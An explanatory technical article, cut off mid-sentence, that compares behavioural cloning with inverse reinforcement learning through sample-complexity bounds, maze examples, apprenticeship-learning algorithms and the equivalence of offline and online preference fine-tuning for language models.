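# Inverse reinforcement learning and the generation-verification gap: when a verifier is cheaper to learn than a policy

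## Two ways to learn from an expert

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to define, as when a person steers a robot arm through a grasp or writes an example answer for a chatbot. It has two main methods. Behavioural cloning fits a rule for choosing actions directly to the expert's recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first estimates a reward (a score for behaviour) under which the expert does well, and then computes a rule for choosing actions that scores highly.

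The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's example routes to learn from. Behavioural cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. IRL might learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and a route planner can apply that preference to streets outside the examples.

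IRL is the less direct method and requires more computation. Gokul Swamy, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues have argued that it can still need less human data, because in many tasks judging an output is simpler than producing one. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), describes learning a reward first as trading compute for data. Determining when this trade is possible requires a fairly exact account of what each method learns and how many examples it needs.

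### A maze

In a maze of 100 squares with one goal, an expert who knows the maze walks to the goal several times, from various starting squares, while a camera records each walk. The state is the square the walker is on, and the action is a move up, down, left or right. The horizon is the number of decisions in one attempt, here at most 50. A trajectory is the full sequence of squares and moves in one attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced.

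A policy gives the probability of each move in each square. Running a policy produces trajectories, so the literature also uses the word generator for it. A reward attaches a number to behaviour. In the maze it can be −1 for every move before the goal and 0 afterwards, as in a small grid world that Gammelli and colleagues set as an exercise, and the total for an attempt is then minus the number of moves. Because a reward scores a trajectory without producing one, it is a verifier. (In a narrower usage a verifier returns only one of two verdicts, correct or incorrect.)

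The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon is the maximum length of the answer. A trajectory is a prompt with its complete answer.

The Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following some policy, usually the best one. It shows which way to turn in the maze, which the reward doesn't do directly because it is the same for every move short of the goal. If the walker is in a corridor three moves from the goal, a step towards the goal has a Q-value of −3. A step away has a Q-value of −5, since it uses up one move and leaves four to go. Anyone who has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the highest value in each square.

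### Behavioural cloning and the cost of a large class

Behavioural cloning starts from a policy class, the set of policies among which the learner chooses, and usually picks by maximum likelihood: it selects the policy under which the recorded data are most probable. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log π(action | state),

where π is the policy and the sum runs over every recorded move. Nothing is lost by treating the moves one at a time. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting square, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Only the policy's factors differ between one candidate and another, so the rest drop out of the comparison. A language model that learns to predict the next token of human-written answers is doing behavioural cloning in exactly this sense.

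How many demonstrations does this take? A standard result covers the case where the class Π is finite and contains the expert's own policy. In the form given by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and the logarithm is natural. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of the learned policy and the expert. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 2 when they do not overlap. The error is roughly log |Π| divided by n.

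A larger policy class needs more data because it contains more wrong policies that could, by chance, fit a handful of demonstrations as well as the right one does. For any single wrong policy with error at least ε, the probability of such a fit shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations n, roughly as e^(−nε). With |Π| candidates, the probability that at least one wrong policy fits can be as high as |Π|e^(−nε). To keep this below δ, n must be at least log(|Π|/δ)/ε. Solving for ε gives the bound, up to the constant.

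In the maze, if the learner allows any fixed choice of one move per square, there are 4^100 possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 139. The bound then requires about 2,800 demonstrations for D² to be at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the learner already knew that the expert's policy was one of only 100 candidates, about 150 would be enough. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may well need fewer. In other problems too, the number of demonstrations the bound requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible policies. For infinite classes, other measures of size replace the count. For policies that are linear in d parameters, for instance, Foster and colleagues obtain an error of about d/n.

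A small distance between trajectories also implies a small loss of reward. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same move in the same square, the learned policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4RD², where R is the range of the total reward, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. If the expert's actions vary at random, Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall in general shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

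The counting argument applies equally to a learner that chooses a reward by maximum likelihood from a reward class. So if the right reward belongs to a much smaller class than the right policy, the learner should need fewer examples to find it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

An obvious way to do IRL would be to search for the reward that the expert is actually maximising. Unfortunately the demonstrations do not determine it. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included, and many less trivial rewards fit the same behaviour too. Modern methods avoid the difficulty by seeking a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in the class. Write J(π, r) for the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, and E for the expert's policy. The problem is then

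minimise over π, maximise over r: J(E, r) − J(π, r).

This is a zero-sum game. One player chooses the reward that best separates the expert from the learner, and the other changes the learner's policy to reduce that difference. In practice, the first player is a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Its output is the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves the policy by trial and error.

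In the maze, the learner might wander at random at first. The reward player compares its walks with the demonstrations and puts high reward on the corridor that leads to the goal, because the expert often goes there and the learner seldom does. The policy player trains against this reward, and the learner then never leaves the corridor, so the next reward penalises staying there. The rounds continue until no reward in the class gives the expert more than a small advantage over the learner.

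At that point the learner no longer needs to know the true reward. If the expert's advantage is at most ε under the reward that separates the two policies most, it is at most ε under every reward in the class, which is assumed to include the true one. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of moves and the number of dead ends entered, and the weight vector has length at most 1. If a policy's average features are within ε of the expert's, its expected reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are.

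The rounds may not converge on their own. Swamy gives a toy example with two options whose losses alternate between 0 and 1 and a third whose loss is always 0.01. A player who always picks whatever was best in the previous round has a loss of 1 every time. The policy player needs a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. In this example, such an algorithm ends up on the third option. When one player uses a no-regret algorithm and the other always plays its best response, the game comes within ε of equilibrium in a number of rounds typically polynomial in 1/ε.

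Behavioural cloning can learn from the recorded demonstrations alone. IRL uses the same demonstrations and needs no further input from the expert, but it also has to try out policies in the environment or a simulator and repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem.

Much of the theory replaces the best policy with the soft-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Where actions have certain effects, as in the maze or in writing text, this policy has a simple form. Among trajectories from the same starting state,

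probability of a trajectory = exp(its total reward) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A particular route of 10 moves is then e², or about 7.4, times as probable as a particular route of 12. Better behaviour is exponentially more probable, but the longer route remains possible, and an expert who sometimes takes it does not contradict the model. The soft-optimal policy has a Q-function of its own, the logarithm of the sum of exp(total reward) over every way of completing the trajectory after a given action. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value under this function.

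### Preferences in place of demonstrations

The closest tests of the claim about data come from language models and mostly use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt where a person or another model has marked one as better. Unlike in imitation, nobody demonstrates the ideal answer. The choice of method is still much the same, because one can either fit a policy to the pairs directly or learn a reward from them first.

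The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that answer A beats answer B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of one point gives 73%, and a difference of three points gives 95%. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Swamy notes that these can arise when the data combine judgments from raters who disagree.

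A reward model is a network that gives a whole answer one score. Developers train it by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, so that the preferred answers in the data receive higher scores than the rejected ones. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), developers commonly build the reward model by replacing the language model's last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

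A policy can also serve as a scorer without any such change. Summing its log probabilities over the tokens of an answer gives a number, and a policy used in this way is an implicit reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the pairs directly. In its simplest form the score of an answer is

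log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer),

where π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. Measuring against the reference discourages the policy from drifting far from it.

DPO in its original form is an offline fine-tuning method, which fits the policy to a fixed set of preference data. Online fine-tuning first trains a reward model on the preference data, then trains the policy on its own new outputs, scored by the reward model. The second stage uses no new human preferences, yet online methods tend to give better results. This is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain information that was absent from the data and the initial model.

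Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Researchers also use this procedure to compare reward models, because with the same policy, a better reward model selects better answers.

### Three meanings of the generation-verification gap

The phrase "generation-verification gap" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments that run them together are easy to find.

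In the theory of computation, the gap is between the number of steps needed to find a solution and the number needed to check one. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that fast. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. For example, if Sudoku is generalised to grids of any size, a completed grid is quick to check, but every known method of solving the hardest grids becomes impractically slow as they grow.

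The generation-verification gap can also refer to how well an existing model judges answers compared with how well it produces them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the gap as the performance gained by reweighting a model's outputs by a verifier's scores. In most of their experiments, the same model generates and verifies. For each question, they sampled 128 answers, had the model judge each one, discarded those it rated poorly, and measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the full set.

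This measured gap does not follow the computational one. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed essentially no gap, although checking a Sudoku is a textbook example of an easy judgement. The model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering raised that by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics in their training data, but not of checking Sudoku. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every size, even for the largest model, which answered 41% correctly. They argue that recognising a right answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it. The gap also depends on how good the generator already is, because filtering can add at most one point to a model that is right 99% of the time. So the measured gap describes particular models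 after training, and is weak evidence of how many examples they needed to learn either skill.

In the sense that matters for IRL, a task has a generation-verification gap if a good verifier is simpler than a good generator, so that a learner needs fewer examples to find the verifier. Swamy connects this to computation through circuits. If a problem is in NP but not in P, a circuit of modest size can check its solutions, but there may be no circuit of modest size that produces them. A learner that must search among larger circuits will probably need more data.

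How hard a task is to compute is only loosely related to how many examples it takes to learn. A program that solves Sudoku by running the checker on every possible grid is slow, but it is only a few lines longer than the checker. A learner that searched among short programs would therefore need hardly more examples to find the solver than to find the checker. The solver's slowness increases the number of examples needed only when the learner is restricted to policies that compute each action quickly, such as neural networks of fixed size. A gap in the number of examples can also exist when the computation is easy. A computer can easily find the shortest way through a maze, yet it may take far fewer demonstrations to locate the goal than to learn the right move in all 100 squares. The case for using IRL to save human data rests on this gap in the number of examples, and "generation-verification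 gap" refers to it from here on.

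## The original case for learning the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from observed optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, their algorithms pick one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies.

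*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives most plainly the reason to expect a reward to be easier to learn than a policy. Abbeel and Ng write that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ...". If so, it is natural to learn the reward. They don't try to prove the presupposition, but they cite some evidence from biomechanics, where researchers had explained complicated arm movements by one simple rule, that the arm moves to minimise jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They refer to Ng and Russell for further discussion.

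Only succinctness directly affects how many demonstrations are needed. Transferability matters when the learner differs from the expert. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy optimal for the expert may not suit a robot with a different body, while the reward may still apply.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng made succinctness precise by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state. The engineer supplies the features, and only the weights are unknown. In highway driving, the features might indicate which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1, so the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

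For a policy π, let μ(π) be the list of k expected feature totals,

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)],

where φ(s_t) is the list of features of the state at step t. The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights. So a learner that matches the expert's k totals earns the expert's reward whatever the weights are, even if it chooses different moves in most states.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights, of vector length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. A mixture of the collected policies, in which the learner draws one at random before each attempt, matches the expert even if no single policy does. For a fixed accuracy and horizon, the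 number of rounds grows at most as k log k.

The number of demonstrations that suffices, with probability at least 1 − δ, for an expected total reward within ε of the expert's is

m ≥ 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

This formula does not include the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. The algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate k averages, and an average over independent walks is as easy to estimate in a large world as in a small one. The logarithm accounts for the chance that any of the k estimates is badly off. The factor of k in front of the logarithm arises because small errors in many averages add up, so the proof requires each average to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner loses a further amount proportional to the largest discrepancy.

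### A test on a large grid

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 regions and gave each region one feature and a weight that had a 90% chance of being zero. The learner saw walks by an expert who acted optimally for the hidden weights.

They compared it with three ways of copying the expert directly. One repeated the expert's move in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each region, either to make the expert's most frequent move there or to choose moves at random in the expert's proportions. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the direct methods needed. The two regional policies never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region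 is too coarse to express the expert's behaviour. When the researchers told the algorithm which regions had non-zero weights, which left fewer features, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

The formula would not have predicted such a large advantage. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, it gives about 100,000 demonstrations to lose at most 10% of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. For the same target, the standard count for copying a deterministic expert, applied to all 4^16,384 ways of choosing one move per square, gives about 227,000. Both are worst-case guarantees and very loose here, but doubling the length of the grid's sides while keeping the same 64 regions would quadruple the second figure and leave the first unchanged.

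The comparison was also uneven. Abbeel and Ng gave their algorithm an exact planner and the exact probability that each move would lead to each square, which none of the direct methods had. They say so openly. Their question was how often an expert must demonstrate a task, and they did not want to use demonstrations to learn how the world works. The direct methods also lacked a policy class of intermediate size, fine enough to express the expert's behaviour and coarse enough to generalise across neighbouring squares. The experiment therefore shows that a compact reward together with a known world beats simple copying, but not how much each contributes.

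A second experiment used a driving simulator with 15 features. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in every case, and the reward weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one. The experiment shows that two minutes of demonstration can be enough, but it doesn't show that copying the driver directly would have needed more, because it didn't test a method that did so.

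### Learning the weights by playing a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a zero-sum game between a reward player, who here chooses the k weights, and a policy player. They also assumed that the engineer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is always better, other things being equal. This makes the weights non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scaled them to sum to 1.

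The game is enormous, since the policy player has as many options as there are deterministic policies. Their solution never lists them. It begins with equal weights on all k features and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
2. Compute that policy's expected total for each feature.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy does on that feature relative to the expert, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

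Weight therefore moves towards the features on which the learner still lags behind, so the next policy has to put more emphasis on them. After the last round, the learner mixes all the policies it has found with equal probability. This procedure is the multiplicative-weights method, which Freund and Schapire had developed for repeated games. For a fixed accuracy, it needs a number of rounds proportional to log k, compared with k log k for the earlier algorithm.

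The number of demonstrations also depends only on the logarithm of k:

m ≥ 2 log(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²,

where ε′ is at most a third of the permitted shortfall ε. The factor k has gone because the weights sum to 1. The total error is then a weighted average of the errors in the k features, and cannot exceed the largest of them. For the 64-region grid, with the same accuracy as before, the formula gives about 14,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000. Syed and Schapire don't claim this as an advantage of their algorithm, because they believe that the same analysis applies to the older one.

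They do claim that their learner can outperform a poor expert. An algorithm that matches averages reproduces the expert's faults along with the virtues. In their driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The earlier algorithm reproduced both rates. The new one drove at medium speed and did neither. But it produced the same result with no demonstrations, so all the useful information in this case came from the engineer, who had specified that collisions and leaving the road were bad. This is an extreme case, but in general the demonstrations don't have to supply what an engineer has already built into the reward class.

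The formula also covers a list of candidate rewards. Joshi, Li and colleagues point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) that each candidate can be treated as a separate feature. Choosing a reward then means putting all the weight on one feature, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. We can therefore compare rewards and policies by counting them. Joshi, Li and colleagues also prove a faster rate for tasks that consist of a single answer.

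### The count for a small maze

In the maze of 100 squares, a learner that already knows the form of the reward only has to find out which square is the goal. That leaves 100 possible rewards, compared with 4^100 (about 1.6 × 10^60) deterministic policies.

Suppose that the expert is deterministic, and let the error of a candidate be the fraction of attempts in which it would depart from the expert's walk. By the argument for finite classes, any candidate that agrees with every demonstration has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of demonstrations reaches

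(log N + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where N is the number of candidates. With an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.95, this gives

- (4.6 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 77 demonstrations, for the 100 goals;
- (138.6 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 1,417 demonstrations, for the 4^100 policies.

(The figures of roughly 150 and 2,800 for the same maze used the squared Hellinger distance. For two deterministic policies, a distance of 0.1 means that they differ on only 5% of walks, a tolerance half as large.)

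By this count, learning the reward needs about one eighteenth of the data. Both figures are upper limits that don't depend on what the demonstrations show. If the learner can see where the expert stops, a single walk reveals the goal. A single walk also shows the right move in every square it crosses, so copying the expert would probably take far fewer than 1,417 walks in practice.

### What the map contributes

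A learner that knows only the goal of the maze can't tell which way to turn in a square that the expert never crossed. To choose a move from the goal, it needs a map that shows where each move leads, and it needs to plan a route. The bound for the 100 goals assumes both, because without them the learner couldn't work out which moves a candidate goal predicts.

Now suppose the learner has the map and a rule for breaking ties between equally good moves, such as preferring up, then right, then down, then left. Each goal then has exactly one shortest-path policy, so with 100 goals the learner has only 100 policies to consider and can rule out the other 4^100 − 100. Behavioural cloning could also compute these 100 policies in advance and choose the one that fits the demonstrations. It would need the same 77 examples and wouldn't have to estimate a reward. The learner needs fewer examples because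 it knows the dynamics and can plan, which lets it rule out policies that don't suit any goal.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, give much the same explanation. Direct methods have trouble in states that the expert avoids, because there are few examples of them. They write that indirect methods might need less data, because knowledge of the environment helps these methods generalise to those states.

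Listing the policies in advance is practical for 100 goals but not for a large reward class. An IRL algorithm instead plans for one reward at a time, so it searches the reduced set of policies without listing them. Swamy and his colleagues later proposed a hypothesis with the same structure for large neural networks, in which a simple verifier narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

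The rule for ties can greatly change the bound for copying the expert's exact moves. A maze without loops has only one shortest route between any two squares, so no ties arise. But if the 100 squares form an open 10-by-10 grid, 81 of them lie outside the goal's row and column, wherever the goal is, and each of those has two equally good moves. Every goal then has 2^81 deterministic shortest-path policies, and the bound rises from 77 to about 638. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about questions with many correct answers, where even a small reward class allows an enormous number of optimal policies. A learner that only has to reach the goal as fast as the expert doesn't need to know which of the equally good moves the expert prefers, but it does need a method that doesn't involve learning that preference.

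If the dynamics aren't given, they have to be learned. Syed and Schapire sketch how to estimate them from the expert's demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations in their bound then grows with |S|³|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 100 squares and four moves, this is four million before accounting for accuracy, so the small reward class no longer keeps the number of demonstrations low. The learner can instead explore. If each move always has the same effect from a given square, there are only 400 combinations of square and move to try, and no expert has to be present. The learner then needs few demonstrations only because its own experience replaces them.

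### When every move has its own reward

The argument fails if the reward class is a table with one free number for each state-action pair. In the maze, the table has 400 entries. For any of the 4^100 policies, the table can assign 1 to the move that policy makes in each square and 0 to the other three. If every attempt runs for a fixed number of moves, that policy earns the maximum, and any policy that departs from it along the way earns less. The full table therefore excludes no policy. Joshi and colleagues use the same kind of reward, which marks a policy's own answers as correct, to show that a small policy class always yields an equally small reward class.

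With a table, therefore, the map and the planner don't help. Every policy is optimal for some reward in the class, so all 4^100 policies remain possible and the bound returns to 1,417 demonstrations. The demonstrations give no information about the four entries for a square the expert never visited, so the learner is no better off there than if it had copied the expert directly.

Abbeel and Ng mention this case as a point in favour of their method, since a separate feature for every state and action lets it represent any reward. But the expected totals of those features are how often the expert makes each move in each square, discounted over time, so matching them means copying the expert's behaviour. The 128-by-128 grid would also have 65,536 features instead of 64, which would raise the number of demonstrations their formula requires from about 100,000 to more than 190 million, compared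 with 227,000 for copying the expert.

Syed and Schapire's formula depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, but it assumes that the reward weights sum to 1. A reward that marks one move in each of 100 squares must therefore give each marked move a weight of 0.01. If each marked move is instead worth a full point, a shortfall of ε on the formula's scale becomes 100ε. Keeping the original accuracy means shrinking ε by a factor of 100, and because the formula divides by the square of the error, it then requires 10,000 times as many demonstrations. With a long list of features, the number of demonstrations stays small only if a few features carry most of the reward.

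## The case that fitting the policy directly loses nothing

When developers of language models build the reward model from the same network as the policy, the reward class is about as large as the policy class, as it is with a full table of rewards. There are then good reasons, some of them theorems, to expect that fitting the policy directly will work just as well.

### No new information about human judgement

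The data-processing inequality is a basic result of information theory. It implies that the output of a computation can't contain more information about something outside the computation than the inputs do. Apart from chance, a reward model depends only on the preference data and the network from which training starts. So it can't contain any information about the raters' judgement that was absent from both.

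Swamy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to online fine-tuning. The policy writes new answers, which the reward model scores without any human input. Suppose raters compared answers A and B ten times and preferred A eight times. A reward model that fits these comparisons gives A an 80% chance of winning. If the true rate among raters is 70%, a million more scores from the reward model won't reveal the error. Sampling isn't strictly necessary, since one could in principle compute the soft-optimal policy by working backwards from the ends of all possible answers. That is infeasible for answers of ordinary length, so sampling saves computation, but it adds no information.

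The argument is weaker for a robot in an unfamiliar maze, because the robot can learn where each move leads by trying it. A language model doesn't have to learn what its actions do, since choosing a token simply adds it to the text.

Even for language models, the inequality doesn't settle which method is better. It limits a directly fitted policy too, because that policy also comes from the preference data, and either method could waste some of the information. It also doesn't rule out a benefit when the reward model starts from a stronger network than the policy, since the reward model may then contain knowledge that the policy lacks. Comparing the methods requires working out which policy each one returns.

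### Why both routes can end at the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, offline and online fine-tuning return the same policy if the online method computes the soft-optimal policy for its reward model. The main condition is that the reward class contains exactly the policies' implicit reward models. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes no reference policy and that every optimisation finds the exact optimum.

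The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they coincide. It has four steps:

1. Both methods begin by maximising the same Bradley-Terry likelihood over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same best function. Offline fine-tuning treats it as a policy. If P(answer) is the probability of an answer under that policy, the online method's reward model gives the answer a score of log P(answer).
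2. The soft-optimal distribution for this reward is exp(log P(answer)) / Z, which is P(answer) / Z.
3. Z is the sum of P(answer) over all possible answers, and this sum is 1. At every point in the text the probabilities of the next token sum to one, so adding a token divides up the probability of a partial answer without changing the total. The soft-optimal distribution is therefore P itself.
4. For any policy, expected reward plus entropy equals log Z minus the KL divergence from that policy's distribution to the soft-optimal one. Here log Z is 0, and the directly fitted policy has a divergence of 0, so no policy can do better. Reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline fine-tuning had already found.

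The ten comparisons of A and B give a small example, if these are the only possible answers. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The reward model maximises

8 log σ(d) + 2 log σ(−d),

which is greatest when σ(d) = 0.8, so d = log 4, or about 1.39. The soft-optimal policy makes A four times as probable as B and therefore gives it a probability of 0.8. For the direct method, let p be the policy's probability of A. The Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is then σ(log p − log(1 − p)), which simplifies to p. The likelihood of the data is p⁸(1 − p)², and this too is greatest at p = 0.8. The entropy term matters here. Without it, reinforcement learning would choose A every time, because A has the higher score, and the two methods would disagree.

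The theorem holds even if there are few comparisons, they cover the possible answers poorly, or people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If that model is wrong, both methods make the same mistake. The condition on the reward class is also milder than it looks. An ordinary reward model's scores don't correspond to probabilities that sum to one, but subtracting log Z from every score for the same prompt fixes this without changing any comparison between answers. The main requirement is that the policy class contain the resulting policy.

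Swamy and colleagues assume a single optimum for simplicity, and note that the argument otherwise applies to the whole set of optima. With limited data, this set can be large. Suppose the policy could also give an answer C, which no rater has seen. Every policy that makes A four times as probable as B fits the ten comparisons equally well, whether C has a probability of 1% or 90%. The comparisons don't constrain the reward of C either. Both methods then have the same set of solutions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one a particular training run finds. Online methods tend to give better results in practice, so either some condition of the theorem fails there or the two methods find different solutions in that set.

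### Reference policies and self-play

A similar theorem covers DPO, which scores answers relative to a reference policy. The matching online method maximises reward minus the KL divergence from the reference, instead of reward plus entropy. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, so the odds of A are 1 to 4. The ten comparisons still give a reward difference of log 4, so online fine-tuning multiplies those odds by four, raising A's probability to 0.5. DPO fits a policy whose odds are four times those of the reference, which also gives 0.5.

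This version also assumes that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimal policies for both DPO and the objective without a reference. Otherwise, combining a policy in the class with the reference can produce a policy outside the class, and the two methods may then return different policies from within it.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2024, learns from demonstrations by treating the expert's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected, then training on these pairs much as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues analyse a variant with a linear loss instead of the logistic one. Each update then has two terms. The first is the ordinary behavioural cloning update, which makes the expert's answers more probable, and the second makes the model's own samples less probable. The second term averages to zero. If the model has two possible answers,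 with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small increase in p changes their log probabilities at rates of 1/p and −1/(1 − p). Weighting each rate by the probability of its answer gives 1 − 1 = 0.

On average, this variant of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as behavioural cloning, whatever the policy class, and its samples only add noise. The result doesn't extend to the logistic loss, and it assumes the samples come from the current policy, not an earlier version.

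### Behavioural cloning on long tasks

These equivalences compare two ways of using the same data, and both could be inefficient. For demonstrations, there was a long-standing reason to think behavioural cloning was inefficient. One mistake can take a cloned policy into states the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing and makes more mistakes. If a task has a horizon of H steps, each worth up to one point, the first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can lose up to H points. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

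Foster and colleagues show that this growth isn't inevitable. For a deterministic expert, their bounds on the squared Hellinger distance and on the resulting loss of reward combine. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning by maximum likelihood falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is again the range of the total reward. The horizon does not appear in this formula.

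The proof considers whole attempts instead of single moves. If the expert and the learner start from the same square, they stay in the same state until they first choose different moves. The probability that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is in control, so the expert's walks are enough to estimate it. The learner loses reward only on attempts with a disagreement, and at most R on each. The older analysis started from the average error per move, which has to be multiplied by the horizon to bound the error over an attempt.

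The horizon can still affect the number of demonstrations needed through R. If every step is worth up to one point, R equals H, and the number needed grows in proportion to the horizon. The horizon can also increase the size of the policy class. In the maze, allowing a different choice at each of the 50 time steps raises the number of policies from 4^100 to 4^5,000, and the standard requirement from about 2,800 demonstrations to about 139,000. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical systems avoid this increase by using the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

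A third condition is that the policy class contains the expert's policy. If even the best policy in the class gets a fraction ε of moves wrong, a method that minimises the number of wrong moves can lose an amount proportional to RHε. Maximum-likelihood cloning can avoid the factor H, but only under a stricter condition on how closely some policy in the class matches the expert's trajectories.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions, two possible rewards and two candidate policies. Every method has an expected shortfall at least proportional to H/n for at least one of the rewards. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches, so it applies to IRL too. But the reward class in this problem is as large as the policy class, so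 the result doesn't rule out an improvement when the reward class is much smaller.

Experts whose actions vary at random, as human writers' choices do, are harder to copy. When each step can earn up to one point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even with only two candidate policies, and no method avoids this in the worst case. If no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, the number grows only linearly.

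Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at 1 or less, and gave the imitator the expert's network architecture so that it could represent the expert's policy. The imitator's shortfall hardly depended on the horizon for the walking robot, and became slightly smaller on longer tasks in Beamrider. These conditions favour the theory, but the results show that long tasks needn't ruin a cloned policy.

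A third experiment, in which a small language model learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order, went differently. With the same number of demonstrations, the shortfall grew as the sequences became longer. The expert network's weights grew too, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that longer sequences need a more complex policy. So a guarantee with no explicit dependence on the horizon is of limited help if the policy becomes harder to learn on longer tasks. A simple reward might have an advantage here, provided it stays simple as the task gets longer.

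### IRL as maximum likelihood over a restricted set

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an equivalence for demonstrations that doesn't require the reward and policy classes to match. They study IRL as a game between a reward player and a policy player, with a bonus of β times the policy's entropy. For a given reward, let J* be the highest expected total reward plus entropy bonus that any policy can attain. The method chooses the reward that minimises

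J* − (average total reward of the demonstrations).

It thus looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is as close to optimal as possible.

If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action always has the same effect, the soft-optimal policy for a reward satisfies

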